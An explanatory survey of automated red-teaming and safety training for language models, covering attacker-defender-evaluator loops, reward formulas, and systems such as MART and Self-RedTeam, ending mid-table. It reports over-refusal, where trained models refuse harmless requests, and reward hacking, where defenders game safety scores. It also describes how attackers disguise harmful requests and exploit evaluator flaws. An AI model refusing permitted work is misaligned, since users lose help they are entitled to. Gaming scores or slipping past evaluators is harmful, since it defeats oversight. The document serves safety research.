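# Attacker, defender and evaluator: automated safety training of language models, and how far it works without human labels

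## The three roles and how a training round works

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After its initial training on large amounts of text, it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In safety training, developers then adjust the model's weights until it refuses requests such as help with a crime but still answers the rest. They usually train it on a fixed collection of hostile prompts. Some come from red-teamers, people whose job is to provoke bad answers, and others are known jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that a model trained on a fixed collection remains vulnerable to attackers who change their approach.

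Automated safety training runs models in a loop. An attacker writes or rewrites prompts to draw a harmful answer, or a needless refusal, from the defender, which is the model that the developers want to make safe. An evaluator (many papers say "judge") scores the defender's answers, and the scores supply the training signal. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) calls this division of labour the "mainstream paradigm" of safety alignment.

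The phrase is fair as an account of who does what. It is a poorer guide to which models actually train, because many systems merge two of the roles or leave one fixed:

- Self-RedTeam, the system in Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one set of weights as both attacker and defender, an arrangement known as self-play. A ready-made classifier does the scoring.
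- AdvGame, from Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, keeps two separate models and updates both in the same run, so that each adapts to the other (co-training). Its evaluator never changes.
- AdvGRPO, the system of Bullwinkel and colleagues, can also run with a frozen defender, in which case only the attacker learns.
- TARS, from Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, has no trained attacker at all. Its harmful prompts come from existing datasets and from an automated search for weak points in an early version of the defender.

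TriPlay-RL is the unusual one here, since it trains the evaluator as well.

### One seed prompt through a round

A round starts from a seed prompt, an undisguised request. Suppose the seed asks for software that would destroy someone else's files.

The attacker receives the seed with an instruction to disguise it, and returns a rewrite that must keep the seed's purpose. Without this requirement, the attacker could score well by dropping the request and writing about something else. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker a small reward when a classifier puts the rewrite in the same class, harmful or harmless, as the seed. Tan and colleagues use a separate judge model to check whether the core meaning survived, and in AdvGame an unfaithful rewrite can never beat a faithful one.

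The defender then answers the rewrite without seeing the seed or its label. It might produce the software, refuse flatly, or give safe information on a related subject, which Paulus and colleagues call deflecting.

The evaluator then scores the exchange, and the form of the score varies between systems. In Self-RedTeam, the score is three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. AdvGRPO's evaluator returns numbers between 0 and 1, while AdvGame's evaluator only picks the better of two answers. The evaluators in AdvGRPO and AdvGame judge the answer against the original seed, so a disguise that works on the defender won't necessarily work on the evaluator.

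The round ends with an update to the models. If the defender produced the software, the training algorithm changes the attacker's weights to make such rewrites more likely, and the defender's weights to make such answers less likely. The next round starts from another seed, and the attacker faces a slightly different defender. AdvGame updates both models at every step, while AdvGRPO switches between them every ten steps in its full recipe, and TriPlay-RL gives each role its own training phase. A full run repeats the round many times; Liu and colleagues sample 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless.

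### Attack success, and why it cannot be the only score

The standard measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts whose answers the evaluator counts as harmful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{succ}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If 40 of 400 attacks draw a harmful answer, the ASR is 10%. Researchers use ASR to measure both attackers, which should score high, and defenders, which should score low. The rate depends on which attacks are used and on the evaluator that decides what counts as harmful. Tan and colleagues use the commercial model GPT-5.2 as the evaluator when they test their attacker, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Two papers' ASRs can be safely compared only when both the attacks and the evaluator match.

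A defender can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, and a reward for harmlessness alone encourages this. If the reward is +1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one, with no other term, a refusal always earns +1 because it is never harmful. A real answer has some chance *p* of being judged harmful by the evaluator, so its expected reward is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is above zero. Refusing is therefore the better policy on every prompt, even a harmless one, where the evaluator might judge the defender's answer harmful.

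Kim and colleagues saw this in early runs, when they trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, only on harmful prompts and with only a safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests too. They classed the result as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

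This failure is called over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers measure its opposite, benign compliance, as the share of such requests that the defender answers. XSTest, a common benchmark for it, contains harmless questions that sound alarming. Liu and colleagues reported an extreme case when they applied an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta for comparison. Harmful answers nearly vanished, but compliance on XSTest fell from 0.924 to 0.004. On a Qwen model from Alibaba, it fell less, from 0.948 to 0.552. The exact values deserve some caution because a competing team ran these tests, but LLM-LAT would have ranked near the top on ASR alone.

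The usual remedy is to add harmless seeds to the loop and reward the defender for answering them. The attacker rewrites these too, trying to make them look dangerous enough that the defender refuses. In Self-RedTeam, the defender's reward has two main parts: ±*h* for whether the answer is harmless and ±*f* for whether it was right to refuse or answer. A defender that refuses everything earns *h* + *f* on harmful prompts but only *h* − *f* on harmless ones, so it averages *h* when there are equal numbers of each. A defender that refuses only the harmful ones earns *h* + *f* on every prompt. Self-RedTeam gives full reward for refusing a harmful request, whereas TriPlay-RL gives 0 and reserves +1 for an answer that is both safe and useful.

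Even with harmless seeds in the mixture, there is a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Kim and colleagues trained on five mixtures, from 10% harmful prompts to 90%, and found that a larger harmful share made the model safer but also made it refuse more. At a given mixture, training the model to reason before it answered improved the trade-off. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, still describe over-refusal as a frequent effect of safety training, and they warn that the reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a response already settled. So when developers choose the seeds, they are deciding how many needless refusals to accept for a given amount of safety.

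### From a score to new weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, without ideal answers to copy. The model generates a text, the evaluator returns a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes texts that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a long-established algorithm, estimates the expected score with an additional value model. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. For an attacker, this penalty helps keep the prompts readable, because the reference model is very unlikely to write gibberish, even gibberish that would score well.

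Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with its neighbours. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. TARS, TriPlay-RL and AdvGRPO all use some form of it.

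Suppose an attacker produces four rewrites of one seed and only the third gets a harmful answer, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, in the population form that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, is 0.433. The successful rewrite gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Other groups of four give the following results.

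| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a 1 | Advantage of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | set to 0 |

A lone success is reinforced more strongly than a success in an evenly split group. This is a side effect of the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose scores vary little.

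The bottom row, where all four rewrites fail, matters more for safety training. The formula would divide zero by zero, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, and the attacker learns nothing from that seed. It would also learn nothing from four successes. Similarly, a defender that blocks every attack in a group gets identical scores and learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore works best when the two sides are close enough in strength that some attacks succeed and some fail. Graded scores help because four failures can still get different scores, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.

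Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a comparison, in which a judge has marked one of two outputs as the winner. Standard practice before it was to fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both steps. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, the best policy that stays near the reference model has a known formula in terms of the reward. Turning that formula round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. What remains is a single loss. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an output $y$ above its value under the reference model. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ on the same prompt, the loss is:

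$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626.

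AdvGame applies this loss to both players, using fresh pairs that its evaluator compares during the run. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are more reliable at choosing the better of two answers than at assigning absolute scores. The method also differs from GRPO in that the evaluator always picks a winner, so two failed attacks still produce an update, although the choice between them may be close to noise. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well a model trained this way handles inputs unlike its training data, and handling such inputs is a large part of a defender's task.

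### Where people come in

Once a loop is running it can go for thousands of steps without anyone labelling an answer. Manual annotation, in the broad sense of any human labour that the loop depends on, enters at four places:

1. Seed prompts. Somebody has to write or select the requests that the attacker rewrites. TriPlay-RL takes its basic requests from HarmBench, and Self-RedTeam draws on a larger public dataset, WildJailbreak.
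2. Written rules. AdvGame's evaluator works from templates that spell out, with examples, what counts as compliance and what counts as deflection. TriPlay-RL's attacker gets written descriptions of rewriting techniques. A change in this wording changes what the whole loop optimises.
3. The evaluator's own training labels. WildGuard, the classifier that scores Self-RedTeam, arrives already trained, and whatever judgements its makers put into it pass into the defender. Tan and colleagues caution that evaluator errors may grow over the iterations of a closed loop.
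4. Final checks. Experts verified the test set on which TriPlay-RL's evaluator shows its accuracy, and the public benchmarks have labels of their own.

A phrase such as "near-zero manual annotation", which Tan and colleagues use of TriPlay-RL, depends heavily on which of these four places it counts.

The loop also covers only part of what a deployed model does. Much of the published work uses open models of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Paulus and colleagues restrict themselves to attacks in natural language, reasoning that separate filters can catch strings of meaningless characters. Most of these systems judge the text of an answer. An agent (a model that runs commands or sends messages on a user's behalf) can do damage through a sequence of actions that each look acceptable alone, and an evaluator that reads one answer cannot assess the whole sequence. AdvGRPO uses conversations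 of up to five turns, but its defender still only writes replies.

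## Separate rounds of attack and defence: DeepMind in 2022 and MART in 2023

In the first automated systems, a model wrote attacks on a fixed version of the defender, and any retraining came afterwards as a separate step. Most research on the problem now uses co-training, in which attacker and defender are trained together, but the main components of co-training come from this earlier work, which began as a substitute for paid human attackers.

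### Attacks written by people

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the manual method in detail. 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless people would find a reply, and then used those scores to make other models safer.

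People therefore acted as both attacker and evaluator, and the quality of their work was uneven. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Because workers were paid per task, they had an incentive to reuse one template, and some did so repeatedly. Agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was also poor. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55 at best. Any automated evaluator trained on labels like these learns from inconsistent judgements.

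The collection also had gaps. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although their training data included Python. The released dataset lacks a family of role-play attacks that the researchers found in their own informal testing.

Ganguli and colleagues call manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow. The wages look modest, though. At the Mechanical Turk rate of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. The bigger difficulty is probably that people have to repeat the search each time the model is retrained, because its weaknesses change.

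### A language model as the attacker

Seven months earlier, DeepMind had published an automated alternative, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one language model to question another. The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot that DeepMind made by putting a hand-written prompt in front of its 280-billion-parameter language model, Gopher. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The evaluator, a smaller Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. It was trained on labels from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset of conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots, and it matched those labels 84.5% of the time.

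The researchers tried four ways of generating questions:

- In zero-shot generation, the attacker simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million distinct questions, and 18,444 of them drew an offensive reply.
- Few-shot generation put five of those questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, with a strong preference for ones that had worked.
- Supervised learning fine-tuned the attacker on the successful zero-shot questions.
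- Reinforcement learning started from the supervised attacker and rewarded it according to the evaluator's score for the reply.

They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as the questions become more alike, and with the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
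| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The constant α sets how hard the training holds the attacker to its starting point. If *r* is the evaluator's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward and the quantity that training minimises are:

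$$R = -\log(1 - r), \qquad L = \alpha\, L_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{RL}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises drift from the starting model, and $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the expected reward rises. The reward rises steeply as *r* approaches 1: a reply with *r* = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with *r* = 0.99 earns 4.6. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of offensive replies, but the attacker had more or less stopped searching for new weaknesses. At α = 0.3, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

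The reward does not discourage this, because the evaluator scores each question separately. A thousand rewordings of one successful question earn as much reward as a thousand different successes, and only the penalty on drift holds the attacker back. A defender trained on these questions would learn mostly how to answer questions about invisibility. This is an early case of diversity collapse, in which the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues still encountered it in 2026.

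Harder questions don't have to be repetitive, however. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker and a stronger preference for successful examples, few-shot generation drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. That is almost the success rate of the mildest reinforcement learning run, with much more variety. But the attacks were cruder, because the evaluator classed 36% of the questions themselves as offensive, compared with 13.5% in that run.

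All these percentages come from the evaluator, which had at least one bias. It initially flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. Perez and colleagues traced this to BAD, where the human provoker always speaks first, so the classifier had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offensive language. Putting a greeting before each question removed the effect. This flaw did not affect the reward, which depended only on replies, but an attacker in training would exploit any similar flaw that did.

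The method found phrases that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 appear nowhere in BAD. Perez and colleagues therefore presented the method as a complement to human testers. They left it to future work to retrain the chatbot on these findings and to train attacker and target jointly. Later systems took up joint training.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

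DeepMind's evaluator still depended on replies that people had marked as offensive. In December 2022 Anthropic did without human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

Their method has two stages. A model trained only to be helpful first answers a hostile prompt, usually badly. It then criticises its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. After four revisions per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

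In the second stage, a feedback model replaces the crowdworker who used to choose between replies. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each hostile prompt, and the separate feedback model is given both, along with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two options, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the training target. This worked much better than recording only which reply won, presumably because the probabilities show how uncertain the feedback model was. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were almost 0 or 1, and the researchers had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to stop the trained model from giving extreme replies.

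The researchers trained a preference model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning against its scores to produce the final assistant. Crowdworkers judged this assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told workers in these tests to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one. The older human labels came from workers who had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion.

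A clearer gain is that developers can change the standard by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels. When too much training made their assistant preachy, with harsh replies and stock phrases of reassurance, Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Other parts of the process still relied on people. They had written 42,496 of the 182,831 hostile prompts, and a model had generated the rest from examples. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues chose the 16 principles in what they call an ad hoc way, and they say they aimed to make human supervision more efficient, not to end it. Constitutional AI also has no trained attacker, so the set of hostile prompts is fixed and does not adapt to what the assistant has already learned to handle.

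### MART: both sides learn, one round at a time

Meta's *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained both an attacker and a defender. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned to follow instructions. People wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, of which roughly 1,700 were used for training. MART selected training examples using two reward models that Meta had built for its Llama 2 chatbot, one scoring an answer's safety and the other its helpfulness.

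Each round ran as follows:

1. The attacker took prompts that had succeeded in the previous round, or the seeds at the start, and wrote new ones in the same vein.
2. The defender answered them, and the reward models scored the answers.
3. Where an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, the attack had succeeded. The new prompt, paired with the older one it imitated, became a training example for the next attacker.
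4. Where an answer passed thresholds for both safety and helpfulness, it became a training example for the next defender.
5. Both models learned to reproduce their selected examples, and the next round began.

The helpfulness threshold guards against over-refusal. In one published example, a curt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, and the filter discarded it. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best.

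Neither side used reinforcement learning, so the defender trained on answers that it had already got right. The attacker trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, but the defender learned nothing from those prompts unless a safe answer was found some other way. To find such answers, Ge and colleagues also had the defender answer with a safety instruction in front of the prompt in the first round, and in the last round they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the good ones.

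They ran four rounds. The violation rate, their name for the share of answers that the safety model scored below 0.5, changed as follows.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human-written prompts | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's human-written attacks | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

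The first row gives the headline result, a fall of 84.7%. The reward model that produced these figures had also chosen the training data, so Ge and colleagues asked people to rate the answers as well. By the human ratings, which are the better guide to the size of the improvement, the violation rate on the same prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a little over half. The evidence that the defender had merely learned to write answers the reward model would score as safe is weak, because people also found about twice as many violations as the reward model did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were not trained with MART. On Anthropic's prompts, people found fewer violations in the trained defender's answers than the reward model did.

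Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% between the first round and the fourth on the researchers' own test questions. Llama 2-Chat, which over 350 people had red-teamed for Meta over several months, was still safer, with a human-rated violation rate of 4.2% on the held-out prompts. MART's 8.0% is a respectable result for about 1,700 training prompts, but the two reward models also relied on human judgements.

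Training the attacker helped. Ge and colleagues compared their trained attacker with one in DeepMind's few-shot style, which is given examples but whose weights stay fixed. The few-shot attacker drew the fewest violations and improved the defender least. They also tried attacks that append machine-optimised strings to a request. These were the strongest in the first round but weakened after the defender had one round of safety training.

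They stopped because only about a tenth of the attacks still succeeded (last row of the table), which left too little material for another round. They suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, from human red-teamers or other jailbreak methods.

### Each side a round behind

In round *i*, the exchanges between the attacker $A_i$ and the defender $D_i$ supply the training data for both $A_{i+1}$ and $D_{i+1}$. Each new model is therefore trained against the previous version of its opponent. $A_{i+1}$ has learned what worked on $D_i$ but now attacks $D_{i+1}$, which has learned from the prompts of $A_i$.

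Ge and colleagues had made a similar complaint about earlier work, in which attackers were mainly designed for a target that never changes. Tan and colleagues later argued that earlier automated attackers relied on fixed, generic criteria and so drifted away from the defended model's weaknesses, and that even those that adjusted to the model's replies did not keep developing their own abilities. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, extends the complaint to defenders. It argues that attackers adapt to whatever defences developers deploy, so a static training signal lags behind new attacks.

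MART's figures support the objection only in part. In round 2 the retrained attacker did slightly better than before (31.89% against 29.74%) even though the defender had also improved, so knowledge that was one round old was evidently still useful. By round 4 nine attacks in ten were failing. Staleness may be one reason, but the cause may also be the small stock of seeds, or that the attacker learns only by imitating its own successes. Separating these causes would take a run with the same models and more frequent updates.

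Separate rounds were still in use in 2025. *MTSA* (2025), a method for making models safer over several turns of conversation, used MART as a baseline. *Active Attacks* (2025) kept the rounds for a different purpose, to push the attacker towards weaknesses it has not yet explored. It fine-tunes the target after each round so that the attacker's old successes no longer earn a reward. The more common response has been co-training, which shortens the interval between updates. Self-play shortens it the most, because the attacker always faces the current defender.

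## Self-RedTeam: one model plays attacker and defender

Liu and colleagues released Self-RedTeam, their self-play system, in June 2025 and presented the final version at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a certain end point, and they test the system on five models. The experiments are better evidence for the approach than the theorem, because the theorem's conditions are far from what happens in training.

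### One model, two instructions

The model's role depends on the instruction it receives. As attacker, it gets a seed prompt to disguise, and as defender, it gets a message to answer. In both roles it first writes out its reasoning, which Liu and colleagues hide from the opponent and the evaluator.

The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A quarter of the defender's prompts are therefore unchanged harmful requests, a quarter are unchanged harmless ones, and half are rewrites, split equally between harmful and harmless seeds.

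Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because two would need twice the memory. They also wanted to know whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots without an outside adversary. But one set of weights then has to learn from opposite rewards. Once the defender wins most rounds, for example, nearly every attack gets a negative reward, including the better ones. The training algorithm, a variant of PPO without a value model, therefore compares attacks only with other attacks and answers only with other answers, a separation that Liu and colleagues found critical.

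Self-RedTeam does not keep the roles fully separate. In the second half of training, the attacker based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25.27% of sampled rewrites, while the three Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's known tendency to over-refuse, which is probably only part of the explanation. They also trained an "abliterated" Llama, a variant stripped of its refusals, which at the start gave safe responses to only 1.4% of one set of toxic prompts. Its attacker still refused 7.21% of rewrites, so the attacker had apparently picked up some of what the defender learned. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that shared weights weaken the attacker.

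### The rewards

WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, gives each exchange three labels. These labels determine the rewards as follows, where *h* is the size of the harm reward and *f* is the size of the refusal reward.

| Prompt | Answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +*h* | +*f* | *h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
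| Harmful | Harmless answer | +*h* | −*f* | *h* − *f* | *f* − *h* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* | −*f* | −*h* − *f* | *h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +*h* | +*f* | *h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Refusal | +*h* | −*f* | *h* − *f* | *f* − *h* |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −*h* | +*f* | *f* − *h* | *h* − *f* |

Two further rewards are separate from the game. For the first, each player gains a fixed amount for keeping its reasoning separate from its output and loses the same amount otherwise. The second applies only to the attacker, which gains *v* when WildGuard puts the rewrite in the same class as the seed and loses *v* when it doesn't.

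Harmless seeds discourage the defender from refusing everything, because each needless refusal gives it 2*f* less reward than an answer would. The faithfulness reward protects the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Without it, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would see mostly prompts it ought to refuse.

A drawback of the second row of the table is that a defender earns 2*f* less for answering a harmful request with safe, useful information than for flatly refusing it. The training therefore favours refusals over deflections.

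WildGuard also labels the rewrite without reference to the seed. If a disguise makes WildGuard classify a harmful request as harmless, the attacker loses *v*, and a defender that correctly refuses the request loses *f*. The attacker is therefore rewarded most for prompts that fool the defender but not WildGuard, whereas real attackers can also use prompts that fool both.

### Theorem 1

For the theorem, Liu and colleagues reduce the game to a single reward, *r*, between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores zero or more, and a refusal scores exactly zero, because it is safe but of little use. The game is zero-sum: whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. Write $\bar r(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ for the average reward when the attacker follows policy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows policy $\pi_D$. The objective is:

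$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \bar r(\pi_A, \pi_D)$$

The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. By Theorem 1, at any Nash equilibrium the defender's policy $\pi_D^*$ gives a safe answer $\pi_D^*(y_A)$ to every prompt $y_A$, meaning that $r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \ge 0$.

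The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still draws an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward at −1. The attacker's equilibrium policy must do at least as well as that, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could get a reward of zero by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

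The rewards used in training don't give refusals a score of zero, as the table shows. The same argument still holds as long as *h* is larger than *f*, because a refusal then always earns a positive reward and a harmful answer always earns a negative one. If *f* were larger, a harmful answer to a prompt that WildGuard had labelled harmless would earn a positive reward, and the guarantee would fail.

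A more serious gap is that a language model samples its answers, so its answer to the same prompt can vary. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, a co-training system with two separate models, note that Theorem 1 then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a defender answers some prompt harmfully one time in ten, scoring −1, and scores 0.5 the other nine times. Its average is 0.35. An attacker that can keep the defender's average at zero with other prompts has no reason to use this one, so the flaw can survive at equilibrium. It can't survive if no safe answer to the prompt scores higher than a refusal, because any chance of harm then pulls the average below zero.

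Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give is then safe. However, they concede that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Jaques, one of the two senior authors, made a strong claim for the result in a talk, Jaques (2025), *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*. She argued that existing safety techniques come with no guarantees, whereas at the equilibrium of this game the defender can respond safely to any prompt. She added, more cautiously, that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. Her caution is justified for several reasons.

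"Safe" in the theorem means that the evaluator's score is zero or higher. If WildGuard misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as harmless, an equilibrium defender may give such answers without penalty. The attacker won't expose the mistake, because it gets no reward for harm that WildGuard misses. But it does get a reward when WildGuard wrongly flags an acceptable answer, so training would push the defender away from such answers.

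The theorem also does not show that training reaches the end point it describes. Players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem does not guarantee convergence, and their runs stop after 200 steps.

A defender at equilibrium could still be useless. Harmless prompts give the defender a chance to earn more than zero, so an attacker that can choose its prompts freely avoids them. Against such an attacker, a defender that refuses everything loses nothing and therefore satisfies the theorem. La Malfa and colleagues show that the equilibria range from this defender to an ideal one that is always safe and as helpful as possible. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the point to attacks spread over several requests, where refusing everything is an optimal defence if the game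 scores only malicious requests. In Self-RedTeam's actual training, the attacker must also rewrite harmless seeds, so refusing everything lowers the defender's reward. Any usefulness the defender keeps comes from these seeds rather than from the theorem.

The proof's remaining condition is that the attacker can produce any prompt, so that it can find one that makes the defender fail and keep using it. But the actual attacker rewrites a given seed prompt, must stay faithful to it, and is penalized for drifting from the starting model.

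Liu and colleagues deal with part of this in the same appendix. The format and faithfulness rewards are not zero-sum, so they reinterpret these rewards as limits on the policies each player may use. Both players must keep to the format, the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless queries. Within these limits the game is zero-sum again, and they conclude that Theorem 1 applies unchanged, but only against attackers that stay within the limits.

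That conclusion is slightly hasty, because the limits seem to rule out both policies the proof depends on, an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt and a defender that refuses everything. The proof can probably be repaired by letting the attacker send the harmful prompt whenever it is free to choose and letting the defender refuse only that prompt.

Training cannot enforce such limits exactly, so it penalises violations with a weight λ. As λ grows without bound, the penalised game becomes the limited one, and for a large enough finite λ its solution is close to the limited game's equilibrium. Liu and colleagues do not calculate how large λ must be. They note that the share of harmless answers settles near 100% during training, which suggests to them that the penalties are strong enough.

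That share comes from games against the system's own attacker, and attacks from other sources succeeded much more often. The largest trained model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, the public dataset that also supplied the seeds. If the model had reached an equilibrium with an unrestricted attacker, this figure would be close to zero, apart from evaluator errors. So it either had not reached an equilibrium or had reached one only with its own, much more limited attacker.

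### Results on fixed benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the two Llama models. A run took two to four hours on four high-end GPUs. The next table gives percentages before and after training. AlpacaEval 2 measures conversational quality as the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4o's, corrected for length.

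| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
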